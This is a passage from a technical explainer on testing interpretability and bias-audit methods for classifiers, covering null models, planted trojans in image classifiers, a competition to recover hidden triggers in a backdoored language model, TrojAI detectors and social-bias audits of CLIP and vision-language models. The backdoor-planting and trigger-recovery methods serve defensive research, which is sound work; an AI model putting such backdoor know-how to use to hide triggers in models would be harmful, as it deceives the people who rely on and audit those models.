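For a linear classifier and 10,000 white-noise images of 784 pixels, the patterns recovered from the two halves of the images should correlate at about 0.80, which gives a reliability of 0.89 for the pattern recovered from all the images. With 1,000 images, the figures are 0.29 and 0.45. Averaging over many splits makes the results less dependent on any one split.

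The two maps being compared must not share data. *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox* (Dotsch, 2026), the manual for a widely used software package, describes a curve that compares the map from the trials so far with the final map. With the default settings, the curve always ends at exactly 1 because its last point compares the final map with itself. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the experiment included enough trials.

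Splitting the noise images shows whether there were enough of them to measure one particular classifier. To check whether the pattern would survive another training run, the prober has to retrain the classifier, as with fooling images and counterfactuals.

### Choosing a null model for a network

A classifier usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so showing that its answers are not random reveals little. Random answers are a more reasonable comparison for people, who get tired and guess. A linear classifier with random weights would get an infoVal of about 14 from 1,000 noise images and a reliability of 0.89 from 10,000, as a trained one would. Its map would accurately show its template, but that template would have nothing to do with any class.

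A better comparison uses null models, which resemble the classifier but lack whatever the prober claims to have found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the whole method to B null models and calculating

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The score must measure the claimed property. For a suspected hospital tag, the score could be the share of the map's squared length that falls in the tag's corner. The map's total length would not work because random weights can produce an equally long map.

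Different null models rule out different explanations.

| Null model | What a low p rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, shuffled among the noise images | Too few samples | Effects of the network's design or of correlations in the input prior |
| Same design, random weights | Patterns that untrained networks of this design also give | Whether the learned feature is proper or spurious |
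| Same training, but with no link between the suspect feature and the label | Other features of the training data as the whole explanation | How much the feature affects answers on real inputs |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal values of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers preserve some information about the words, which a probe can use even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

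Replacing only some of a model's weights with random ones can help locate the source of a pattern. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal values of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word representations that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through layers with random weights they explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, which is evidence that they had learned something about geography beyond what the word representations contained.

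Random weights can make noise averaging difficult, because an untrained classifier may put nearly all the noise in one class. The prober can then reset only some layers, or use a copy of the network saved early in training.

The most relevant null model for a suspected bias is usually a network retrained on data without that bias. Suppose a snowmobile classifier's recovered images contain snow. The prober could train new classifiers on photographs in which snow is equally common with and without snowmobiles, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. If the new classifiers' images contain just as much snow, the snow may come from a generator that tends to draw it around vehicles. If they contain much less, the snow in the first classifier's images probably came from the link between snow and the label in its training data.

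This comparison takes a lot of compute, since reaching a p of 0.05 requires at least 19 retrained networks. It also requires access to the training data and a suspect feature that the prober can remove or balance. Shuffling labels takes much less compute and requires neither, so a prober can use it first to discard patterns that come from too few samples.

### Consistent patterns with several explanations

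A pattern can pass these checks without meaning what it appears to mean. According to the rcisignal guide, infoVal measures a map's size, not its content. Someone asked to choose trustworthy faces could get a high score by consistently responding to a contrast between the upper left and lower right of the image.

More data of the same kind may not settle what a pattern means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with two internal parts that each copy the input, and either copy is enough to produce the output. An explanation that includes either part alone predicts every ordinary answer correctly. Researchers can discover that both parts contribute only by changing them separately.

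A bright spot in the corner of a noise map could similarly arise because the classifier responds to a hospital's tag, to any bright object in that position, or to the brightness of the image's edge. More noise images would make the spot clearer but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the prober would have to change each feature separately in real images.

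## Testing the methods on biases planted in advance

Nobody has a full list of the features a trained classifier depends on, so someone who recovers a pattern by probing usually has no list to check it against. Experimenters can get around this by training a classifier to react to a chosen feature, confirming that it does, and giving it to investigators who don't know what the feature is. They then score how often a method leads the investigators to the feature. Borji and Lin's test with marked digits used a planted feature, but the people who inspected the noise maps already knew where the mark was.

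A complete test also includes classifiers with no planted fault. An investigator who suspects everything will catch every planted fault, so hits mean little without a count of false alarms.

### Twelve trojans in one photograph classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They did this by altering a small share of the training images or labels and then training the network for two more passes through the data. A trojan's success rate is the share of new images containing its trigger that the network gives the planted label.

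| Kind of trigger | Example | Training images altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the picture | Fork → "cicada" | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The third kind is the closest to an ordinary bias. The researchers relabeled some pictures that already contained a fork, without altering the pictures themselves. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on a single class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan" but had no planted effect on other objects. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put the star on pictures of other classes and left their labels unchanged. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

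Casper and colleagues first tested 16 methods of making saliency maps. These methods had a large advantage because the researchers gave them images that already contained a patch trigger. The researchers scored each method by the correlation between the area it highlighted and the patch's true position, over 100 images. Five methods did slightly better on average than a simple edge detector, which ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes, beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion suits patch-sized faults, but the researchers note that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

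The main test used nine synthesis methods, which build inputs that raise a class's score. The researchers gave these methods no images containing the trigger. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. A separate group of 100 people viewed each method's pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another group of 100 did the same with pictures from all nine methods combined. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

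The best result, averaged over the 12 trojans, was 49%. If everyone who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, about 42% of the answers came from people who did recognize it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49. Choosing from a list is also easier than an audit, where the auditor isn't given a list containing the right answer.

The most successful methods used a generator to make patches that changed the classifier's answer when pasted into many different pictures. One of them, SNAFUE, then searched 265,457 patches of real images for the ones the network represented most similarly to the generated patches. Visualizing the target class's score worked fairly well with one way of constructing the image and hardly at all with another. Visualizing the internal neurons most strongly connected to the class was less helpful than visualizing the class itself. Showing people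 the pictures from all nine methods gave the best overall result, but its lead wasn't statistically significant.

No method helped people find the style triggers, even though these were among the strongest in the network. An elephant-skin texture, for example, changed the network's answer every time. Most of the methods paste a patch into a picture or draw an object, whereas this kind of texture covers the whole image.

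The benchmark has two statistical weaknesses. First, when 100 people guess at random, 20 or more will answer a question correctly about 2% of the time, so two or three of the 108 combinations of method and trojan would reach that mark even if the pictures gave no information. Second, everyone in a group saw the same ten pictures, so adding people would not show how well another run of the method would do.

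The test also had no clean network for comparison. People may prefer some options because they are bright or familiar, so the true guessing rate for a smiley could be above 12.5%. To measure this, another group could choose from the same eight options after seeing the pictures that the same methods produce for an untouched ResNet-50.

### Four secret triggers

The network contained four more trojans that the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Entrants knew the four target classes and could use any method to identify the object that triggered each one. They had no list of options, so lucky guesses were very unlikely.

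| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger (success rate) | Spoon (24%) | Carrot (32%) | Chair (18%) | Potted plant (40%) |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore et al. | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
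| Yun et al. | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Two of the five entries named all four triggers, even though the associations work less than half the time. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method measures how sensitive a class is to any concept that a person can name, then ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. Yun's team trained a patch generator and looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but a clean one did not.

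Some of the wrong answers Nguyen got with SNAFUE may reflect real associations that the network had learned from ordinary photographs, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with punching bags. The scoring counts these answers as errors because nobody planted the associations, but an auditor looking for biases might want to know about them.

Tagade and Rumbelow had a related difficulty with their prototypes, which are images they build by raising a class's logit. Maximizing the logit brought out the class's ordinary features and hid the trojan, so they switched to a different objective and added a reward for variety. They report that the ordinary features still tended to dominate.

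The competition also repeated the multiple-choice test with new methods, and Yun's team beat the 49% record. Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method worked for each patch and each natural object, but none worked for the style triggers.

### When nobody mentions the signal

Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious signals instead of trojans, in classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each appearing with one class in the training data. The researchers used the flip rate described earlier, which they call the spurious score, to confirm that the planting had worked and to choose "spurious" and "normal" models to compare.

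The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlight influential pixels. Concept activation measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. None of these methods produces a new input, so the results apply only indirectly to methods that do.

The researchers defined three measures of reliability. The first is whether an explanation points to the signal when the user already suspects it and supplies an image that contains it. The second is for a user who doesn't know about the signal and has only ordinary images. It compares spurious and normal models, because the user can't notice a fault if their explanations look the same. The third measures false alarms by checking whether a normal model's explanation of an image with the signal looks like a spurious model's.

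The table gives the results for attribution maps of hand X-rays with the tag. The numbers are visual similarities, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The last row is a variant of the false-alarm measure.

| Maps compared | Desired value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
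| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first and last rows show the most serious problem. The gradient map resembles a map of the tag almost as much when the model ignores the tag (0.56) as when it relies on it (0.65). A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about whether the model relies on it.

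The second row is harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity, so three of the four methods gave visibly different maps for the two models. But the maps of two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, and a user normally has only one model, so they would have no second map to compare and would not notice the difference.

Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user included them in the list of concepts, but when the list left them out, its results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model. Neither concept activation nor the attribution maps detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

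They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Uninformed participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Informed participants clearly rejected it only when shown concept activation, giving it a median rating of 2. Their median was 3 with the other explanations and 4 with none.

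Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know about the signal, but the ratings in their study are slightly more favorable. On a five-point scale, uninformed people who saw attribution maps or concept scores gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious model a 3, so those explanations did lower trust in the spurious model. With training-point ranking, both models got a 3, which suggests a general loss of confidence. Even for the spurious model, a median of 3 is far from showing that people had identified a fault.

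### Information that people don't see

The failure could occur because the explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal, or because they contain one that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a classifier.

For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a second classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

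The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D(explanations from spurious models, explanations from normal models),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never overlap. In practice the classifiers weren't good enough for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

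| Explanation | Simple 2D shapes | Simple 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above 0.5. In the 3D scenes, the spurious models could be identified almost perfectly from their attribution maps, even for pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used to identify the models.

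They also criticize the earlier measures for having no natural zero point. They constructed an ideal attribution map and one of pure noise, and the earlier measure for users unaware of the signal gave 0.991 for the ideal map and 0.996 for the noise. Their own score was 0.82 for the ideal map and 0.51 for the noise.

This shows that the explanations contain a trace of the planted signal, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown signal. The second classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and half of those had the same signal as the models in the test. An auditor who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for. Training the second classifier on models with squares and testing it on models with stripes would be closer to the real problem. If it still worked, spurious training might leave some general sign that doesn't depend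 on the particular signal.

### Inputs that work but nobody planted

In the tests so far, only the planted feature counts as a correct answer. But a classifier trained to react to one trigger may react in the same way to many other inputs, because training rewards the response to the trigger but doesn't ensure that only the trigger produces it.

A text model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten pieces. If only one in 10³⁰ of these produced the planted output, about 10¹⁷ sequences would still produce it, and the planted sequence would be hard to find among them.

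*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to find triggers planted in a language model. The organizers trained the model to produce 100 harmful target texts, each in response to ten different trigger texts. They gave entrants full access to the model, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. Entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80.

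One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted trigger. The other, recall, measured whether the submissions resembled the planted triggers:

recall = average, over the planted triggers y, of the largest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted triggers x.

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The winning team scored 0.987 on producing the targets but 0.167 on recall. Random sentences from a similar source would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because ordinary sentences share a few words by chance. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target but had learned almost nothing about how the organizers had planted them.

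When entrants started a search from a planted trigger, small changes often produced a trigger that worked better. One team proposed measuring how "tightly" a trojan was inserted by how little a search could improve on its planted trigger. The same team found that starting from a known trigger for one target sped up the search for a trigger for an unrelated target, so the planting had probably changed the model in a way that all the trojans shared.

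With images the match can be much better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In one experiment, researchers optimized small patches on traffic signs to make classifiers give a wrong answer, without specifying which one. Some patches succeeded more than 80% of the time on trojaned classifiers. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most also looked like it.

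The difference probably comes from how much freedom the search had. A small patch on a sign has the same form as most of the planted triggers, which leaves few other ways to succeed. Entrants in the text competition, by contrast, could submit almost any string. Even so, one patch reproduced the effect of a photo-filter trigger, so a patch could match a trigger's effect without matching its appearance.

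A 2025 competition scored the shape of the recovered trigger directly. It used forecasting models instead of classifiers, but the problem is the same. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict spacecraft measurements and planted a short pattern in each. Whenever the pattern appeared in the input, the model would repeat it in its forecast. The 217 teams had to reconstruct the pattern. The error was the average distance from the true pattern as a fraction of its range, capped at 1 at each point.

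| Submission | Error |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organizers' method, adapted from trigger inversion | 0.150 |
| Winner | 0.044 |

Only half the teams scored better than a submission of all zeros. The winner's reconstructions were close to the originals, with small errors in shape and at the edges. Some of the remaining error came from the models, whose output barely changed when the pattern was shifted slightly in time, so a search that relies on that output cannot reliably find the pattern's exact position.

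The set-up also gave the winner some help. Let f be the model, X an ordinary input and T the planted pattern. Because the model repeats the pattern in its forecast,

T ≈ f(X + T) − f(X).

The winner could therefore start with a rough guess, add it to the input, replace the guess with the resulting change in the forecast, and repeat. A classifier returns only a label, so no similar method is available.

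### False alarms in clean models

TrojAI measured false alarms on a large scale. In each round, the organizers trained many models, planted trojans in some of them, and asked several research teams to build detectors that estimate the probability that a model contains a trojan. They withheld some models so that the teams couldn't tune their detectors to them.

Trigger inversion searches for one small change that moves many inputs into the same class. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were faster but did worse on large models. Detectors built for images often failed on text and needed substantial work to adapt. Nobody found a reliable way to remove a trojan completely, and the researchers describe large language models as an unsolved problem because there are so many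 possible triggers.

Depending on the round, between 1% and 14% of the clean models were flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The highest share was 36 of 252. Since separate detectors agreed on these models, they must have resembled trojaned ones in some way.

In some rounds, the suspicious clean models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the others. In the round with 36 such models, half were trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. That dataset may encourage shortcuts that work like triggers, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on it. Reese and colleagues leave the question open and call these models only candidates for a natural weakness.

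The traffic-sign patches were a more direct test. After the researchers set aside the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned classifiers were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. To check that the pattern in a patch mattered, the researchers replaced it with uniform noise or an unfamiliar sign. In nearly every case at the smallest size, these substitutes succeeded less than 10% of the time. Plain black patches occasionally did better, perhaps because they cover part of the sign.

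One of the 45 models in the forecasting competition had no trojan. The right answer for it was a flat line, and any other value at any point counted as a complete miss. This model confused many teams. The winner's procedure stopped correctly without intervention, but the runners-up set their answer to zero by hand after their search kept failing to converge. One clean model is too few to estimate how often a method raises a false alarm.

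### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. For example, with the earlier snowmobile classifier that has a planted mark, moving a picture with neither snow nor a vehicle to the boundary takes ten times as much snow (0.75) as mark (0.075). A search for the smallest change will find the mark first and may never report the snow, although the snow is the bias that affects ordinary photographs.

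Whether a method can produce the right kind of feature seems to matter more than how strongly the classifier reacts to it. Nobody found the style triggers in the ResNet-50, although they worked 82–100% of the time, while four of the five entries in the 2024 competition identified a chair trigger that worked only 18% of the time. A method's record on patches is therefore weak evidence of whether it would find a bias involving texture, blur or lighting.

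Unlike an auditor, investigators of planted faults also know that a fault exists and often which class it affects. In both competitions with image and forecasting models, they could compare the faulty model with a clean one. To make the same comparison for a naturally biased classifier, an auditor would need a model trained on data without the bias, and can't build one before knowing what to remove. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same bias, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

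Several entrants in the 2024 competition improved their results by suppressing features that resemble the target class. This worked because the planted triggers were unrelated to their classes. A method that discards whatever normally accompanies a class would also discard snow when examining the snowmobile class, so it could miss a classifier's reliance on snow.

People who design such tests also select faults, sometimes without meaning to. Kotowski and colleagues dropped the patterns that their models failed to learn properly. The winner of their competition assumed that a person had designed the patterns and began by trying 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves. One pattern was a random oscillation, included to defeat this kind of guess, and the winner recovered that as well. But a bias that arises by accident may not have a simple shape.

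Planted faults are harder to find in other ways. A natural bias usually comes from a pattern in the training data, where an auditor may notice it. No ordinary dataset contains smiley faces on pictures labelled "bullfrog", so looking through the data won't reveal that trojan. An auditor can also guess that a snowmobile classifier might use snow, but has no reason to suspect that a fork in an image makes the classifier label it "cicada".

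Natural biases are difficult partly because, even after someone finds one, it can be unclear whether it is a fault. The link between forks and cicadas obviously is, but Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet will associate forks with food, and whether that is a fault depends on the task.

They also used SNAFUE to search for natural faults in a ResNet-18 with no planted biases. For 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, they pasted patches of real images into pictures of one class to try to get the label of the other. Adding a cat made the network label envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Cats often appear in photographs of cartons, and young children often appear in photographs of tricycles. Across all pairs, 6.9% of the patches worked on at least half of the pictures, compared with 10.4%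 for patches cut from pictures of the target class itself. The method was much weaker between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to get clothing labeled as traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked on half of the pictures.

Reese and colleagues also looked for natural weaknesses by comparing error rates on satellite photographs. Their classifier's error rate for military facilities differed by 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and the rest. They had tried hundreds of time windows and kept the most extreme, but a difference that large would survive a correction for the number of tests. The cause is less certain. Their calculation treats the time of a photograph as unrelated to its other properties, but satellites may pass over different regions at different hours, so the difference could be due to location instead.

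Tests with planted biases have mostly left out biases of intermediate strength. Adebayo and colleagues used only models with a spurious score above 0.85 or below 0.1, and most trojans work nearly every time. Many natural biases are probably of intermediate strength, since a classifier can rely partly on a cue such as snow. An experimenter could test this range by varying how often the signal accompanies the label in training, from no link to a perfect one, and recording how often investigators find the bias at each strength. The results would show the weakest bias a method can detect and its false-alarm rate when there is no bias.

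## Showing that a recovered pattern is a systematic bias

When nobody has planted a bias, an auditor has to combine separate pieces of evidence to show that one exists. Suppose the averaged-noise map for an X-ray classifier has a bright spot in the corner where one hospital puts its tag. Saying that the tag biases the classifier involves several claims of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

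| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is real | It is stronger than patterns from shuffled labels and suitable null models, and it reappears in fresh data | Shuffled labels often give an equally strong pattern |
| The model responds to the feature | Adding or removing the feature changes more answers than a control edit does | The control edit changes just as many |
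| The response occurs on real inputs | The same test works on ordinary photographs, with the feature as it looks in use | The effect appears only in noise or generated images |
| The response recurs | It has the same direction across many inputs and in retrained models | A few odd inputs account for it, or it vanishes after retraining |
| The response does harm | Errors are more common, or one group gets worse outcomes, on inputs like those the model will receive | Errors and outcomes are the same with and without the feature |

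A high infoVal supports only the claim that the pattern is real. Failing a later test can narrow a claim without ending the inquiry. For example, if a response disappears after retraining but the original model is still in use, the response can still be investigated in that model.

The claim of harm also depends on how common the feature is. If a tag changes 3% of the answers on images that carry it, and 1% of a hospital's images carry it, the tag changes about 3 in 10,000 of the answers on that hospital's images. An auditor should look for errors in places where the feature no longer accompanies the right label, such as a second hospital.

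### Intervention tests with a control edit

The most direct way to test whether a model responds to a feature is to change only that feature. The auditor takes images that played no part in finding the pattern, adds the tag to each, and counts how many predicted labels change. The auditor then repeats this with a control patch that matches the tag's size, position, brightness and contrast, which can be made by shuffling the tag's pixels. For images that already have a tag, the auditor can paint over it and compare the result with painting over an equal area elsewhere.

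The control is necessary because almost any edit moves some images across a nearby boundary. If the tag changes the labels of 180 out of 1,000 images and the control patch changes 150, an auditor without the control would report an effect of 18 percentage points instead of 3.

If the two edits had gone to two separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.18 × 0.82/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/1,000) ≈ 0.0166,

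or 1.66 points. The 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 6.3 points, so chance could explain the whole effect.

But an auditor can give both edits to the same images, and then the images that flip under both edits tell us nothing about the difference. Only the others count. If b images flip with the tag alone and c flip with the control alone, the interval for n images is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

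The difference b − c is 30 in every row below. The verdict depends on how many images flip under both edits.

| Flip with both | Tag only | Control only | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 150 | −0.6 to 6.6 points |
| 27 | 153 | 123 | −0.3 to 6.3 points |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.8 to 5.2 points |
| 140 | 40 | 10 | 1.6 to 4.4 points |

We would expect 27 shared flips if the two edits acted independently, and that row gives the same interval as testing the edits on separate sets of images. When 48 or more images flip under both edits, the interval excludes zero. A large overlap is likely in practice, because images close to the boundary tend to flip under any edit. An auditor who records only the totals of 180 and 150 can't recover the overlap.

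Counting every flip can also hide a real effect. Suppose the tag accompanies younger patients in the training data. If 170 of the tag's flips go to "younger" and only 75 of the control's do, the effect on that answer is 9.5 points, compared with 3 when every flip is counted. The auditor should choose the expected direction before running the test. If several images come from one patient, the patient should be the unit of analysis, since those images are likely to flip together. It also helps to use several control patches, because a single patch may happen to resemble something the classifier uses.

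In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention test on four open vision-language models. They took 100 short sentences, each containing both positive and negative words, and showed them to the models as images, changing only the colour of the positive or the negative words. They scored a "positive" answer as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "negative" as −1, then compared the average score with that for the same sentences in black. Colouring positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average by up to 0.42, and colouring negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. The averages for the two LLaVA models never changed by more than 0.06.

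Black text is an incomplete control here, because any coloured word stands out from its neighbours. Comparing two colours on the same words separates a colour's associations from emphasis, and the shifts did vary with the colour. But the response was nearly absent in two of the four models, and it disappeared even in Qwen2-VL-7B on longer sentences with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other. On those sentences, the model always followed the second half, whatever the colours.

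### Race and the basketball class

An early and much-cited claim of hidden bias concerns ImageNet's "basketball" class. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cissé (2017) altered photographs in up to ten small steps, each using the gradient to push the photograph out of its class. They called photographs that kept their label after ten steps "prototypes" and those that lost it after one step "criticisms". Prototypes are therefore relatively far from the decision boundary, while criticisms are very close to it.

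They looked at basketball because its pictures often include people. A picture can show both Black and white people, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Basketball pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cissé describe the pictures behind this contrast only as a "reduced subset" and don't say how many there were. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine prototypes (counts of seven and four) and ten criticisms (counts of two and nine). With samples that small, a contrast this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The pattern is therefore probably real, though this is less certain if Stock and Cissé checked other classes before choosing this one.

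They then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which skin colour was the main apparent difference. A ResNet-101 labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. This is better evidence than the percentages because it shows how the network labels ordinary photographs. But the photographs in each pair also differ in clothes, poses and backgrounds, and choosing pairs by eye makes it easy to favour pairs that show the expected bias.

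The jersey is an obvious rival explanation. To support their reading, Stock and Cissé split one basketball picture into regions and ranked them by importance. Their text names the jersey and the player's skin colour as the most important, but the caption for the same picture lists the writing on the jersey first and then the ball. Other researchers have also treated jerseys as a source of bias. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a 2020 collection of about 800 photographs of basketball and volleyball players that its curators balanced by gender and jersey colour. To separate the explanations, an auditor could edit skin colour while keeping the jersey, edit the jersey while keeping skin colour, and compare both with a control edit. Stock and Cissé also report that pictures of Asian people dressed in red are often labelled "ping-pong ball", but the red clothing could explain that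 label too.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) restates the claim in a stronger form. It reports that 78% of the images the model classified as basketball had Black people in them, and that 90% of the misclassified basketball images had white people in them. The original figures describe the images that were hardest and easiest to push out of the class with an attack. The easiest ones, called criticisms, change label once someone has altered them, which isn't the same as an ordinary mistake. The restated version would be evidence of unequal error rates. Getting that evidence would require comparing accuracy on unaltered basketball images of Black and white players, and repeating the comparison on retrained networks.

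### Social judgements of faces

Photographs of different people differ in many ways at once, which made the basketball pairs hard to interpret. One response is to generate faces in which each attribute varies separately. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. CLIP can score one face as more similar than another to the text "a photo of a friendly person", although it doesn't classify either face as friendly or unfriendly.

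An invented example shows why it helps to vary smiling and age separately. Suppose a smile adds 0.010 to a face's similarity to "friendly" and age adds nothing. If 70% of the young people in a photo collection smile and 40% of the old people do, young faces will score 0.003 higher on average, and an auditor who compares only the averages will report an age bias that doesn't exist. If CLIP also scored old faces 0.003 higher than young ones for the same expression, the two effects would cancel and the auditor would miss a real age bias.

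Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 faces produced by a generative adversarial network. The set had 100 starting identities, each in six versions (Asian, Black or white; woman or man), with 30 pictures of each version that varied age, smile, lighting or pose. Nine people had rated every picture to check that the changes worked. The researchers subtracted each face's similarity to a neutral text such as "a photo of a person", because that similarity already differed between groups.

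The study also checked what the scores mean by comparing the effects of lighting and pose with the effect of smiling. Changing the lighting or pose raised or lowered a face's similarity to positive and negative words together, so these changes seem to affect how easily CLIP can process the face. Smiling moved the similarity to positive and negative words in opposite directions, as a social judgement should.

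Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. This ranking depends on how far the experimenters varied each attribute, so it isn't a fixed property of CLIP. Auditors who ignore expression could mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of age or race. Most notably, Black women's faces had the lowest similarity to competence words of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling.

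In the synthetic faces, similarity to competence words fell steeply with age for Black women, but neither this nor the other age trends for Black women were evident in two collections of real photographs, with 38,744 and 14,630 images. Hausladen and colleagues could compare only the results for age, since the photo collections have no labels for expression. They think that uncontrolled differences in the photographs hid the effect. That could be right, but the generator could also draw older Black women in some peculiar way that CLIP responds to. Six summary measures of bias were similar for the synthetic and real faces, but similar averages don't show that one particular trend exists in both. The researchers also found small differences in brightness between the groups' faces. I'd want to see the trend reproduced by editing real photographs to age the faces before treating it as a fact about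 how CLIP handles real people. The study also covers only one version of CLIP, and it measures similarities, so it doesn't show whether anyone would be treated worse.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 real photographs of people at work in six occupations. They used an image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. A check found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the edited pictures. The researchers then showed five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, seemed more educated, or would be more comfortable to approach.

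The models tended to pick men when comparing income and women when asked whom they would rather approach. In the income comparisons, they often passed over Black women and favoured white men. The direction of a gender bias can therefore depend on the question.

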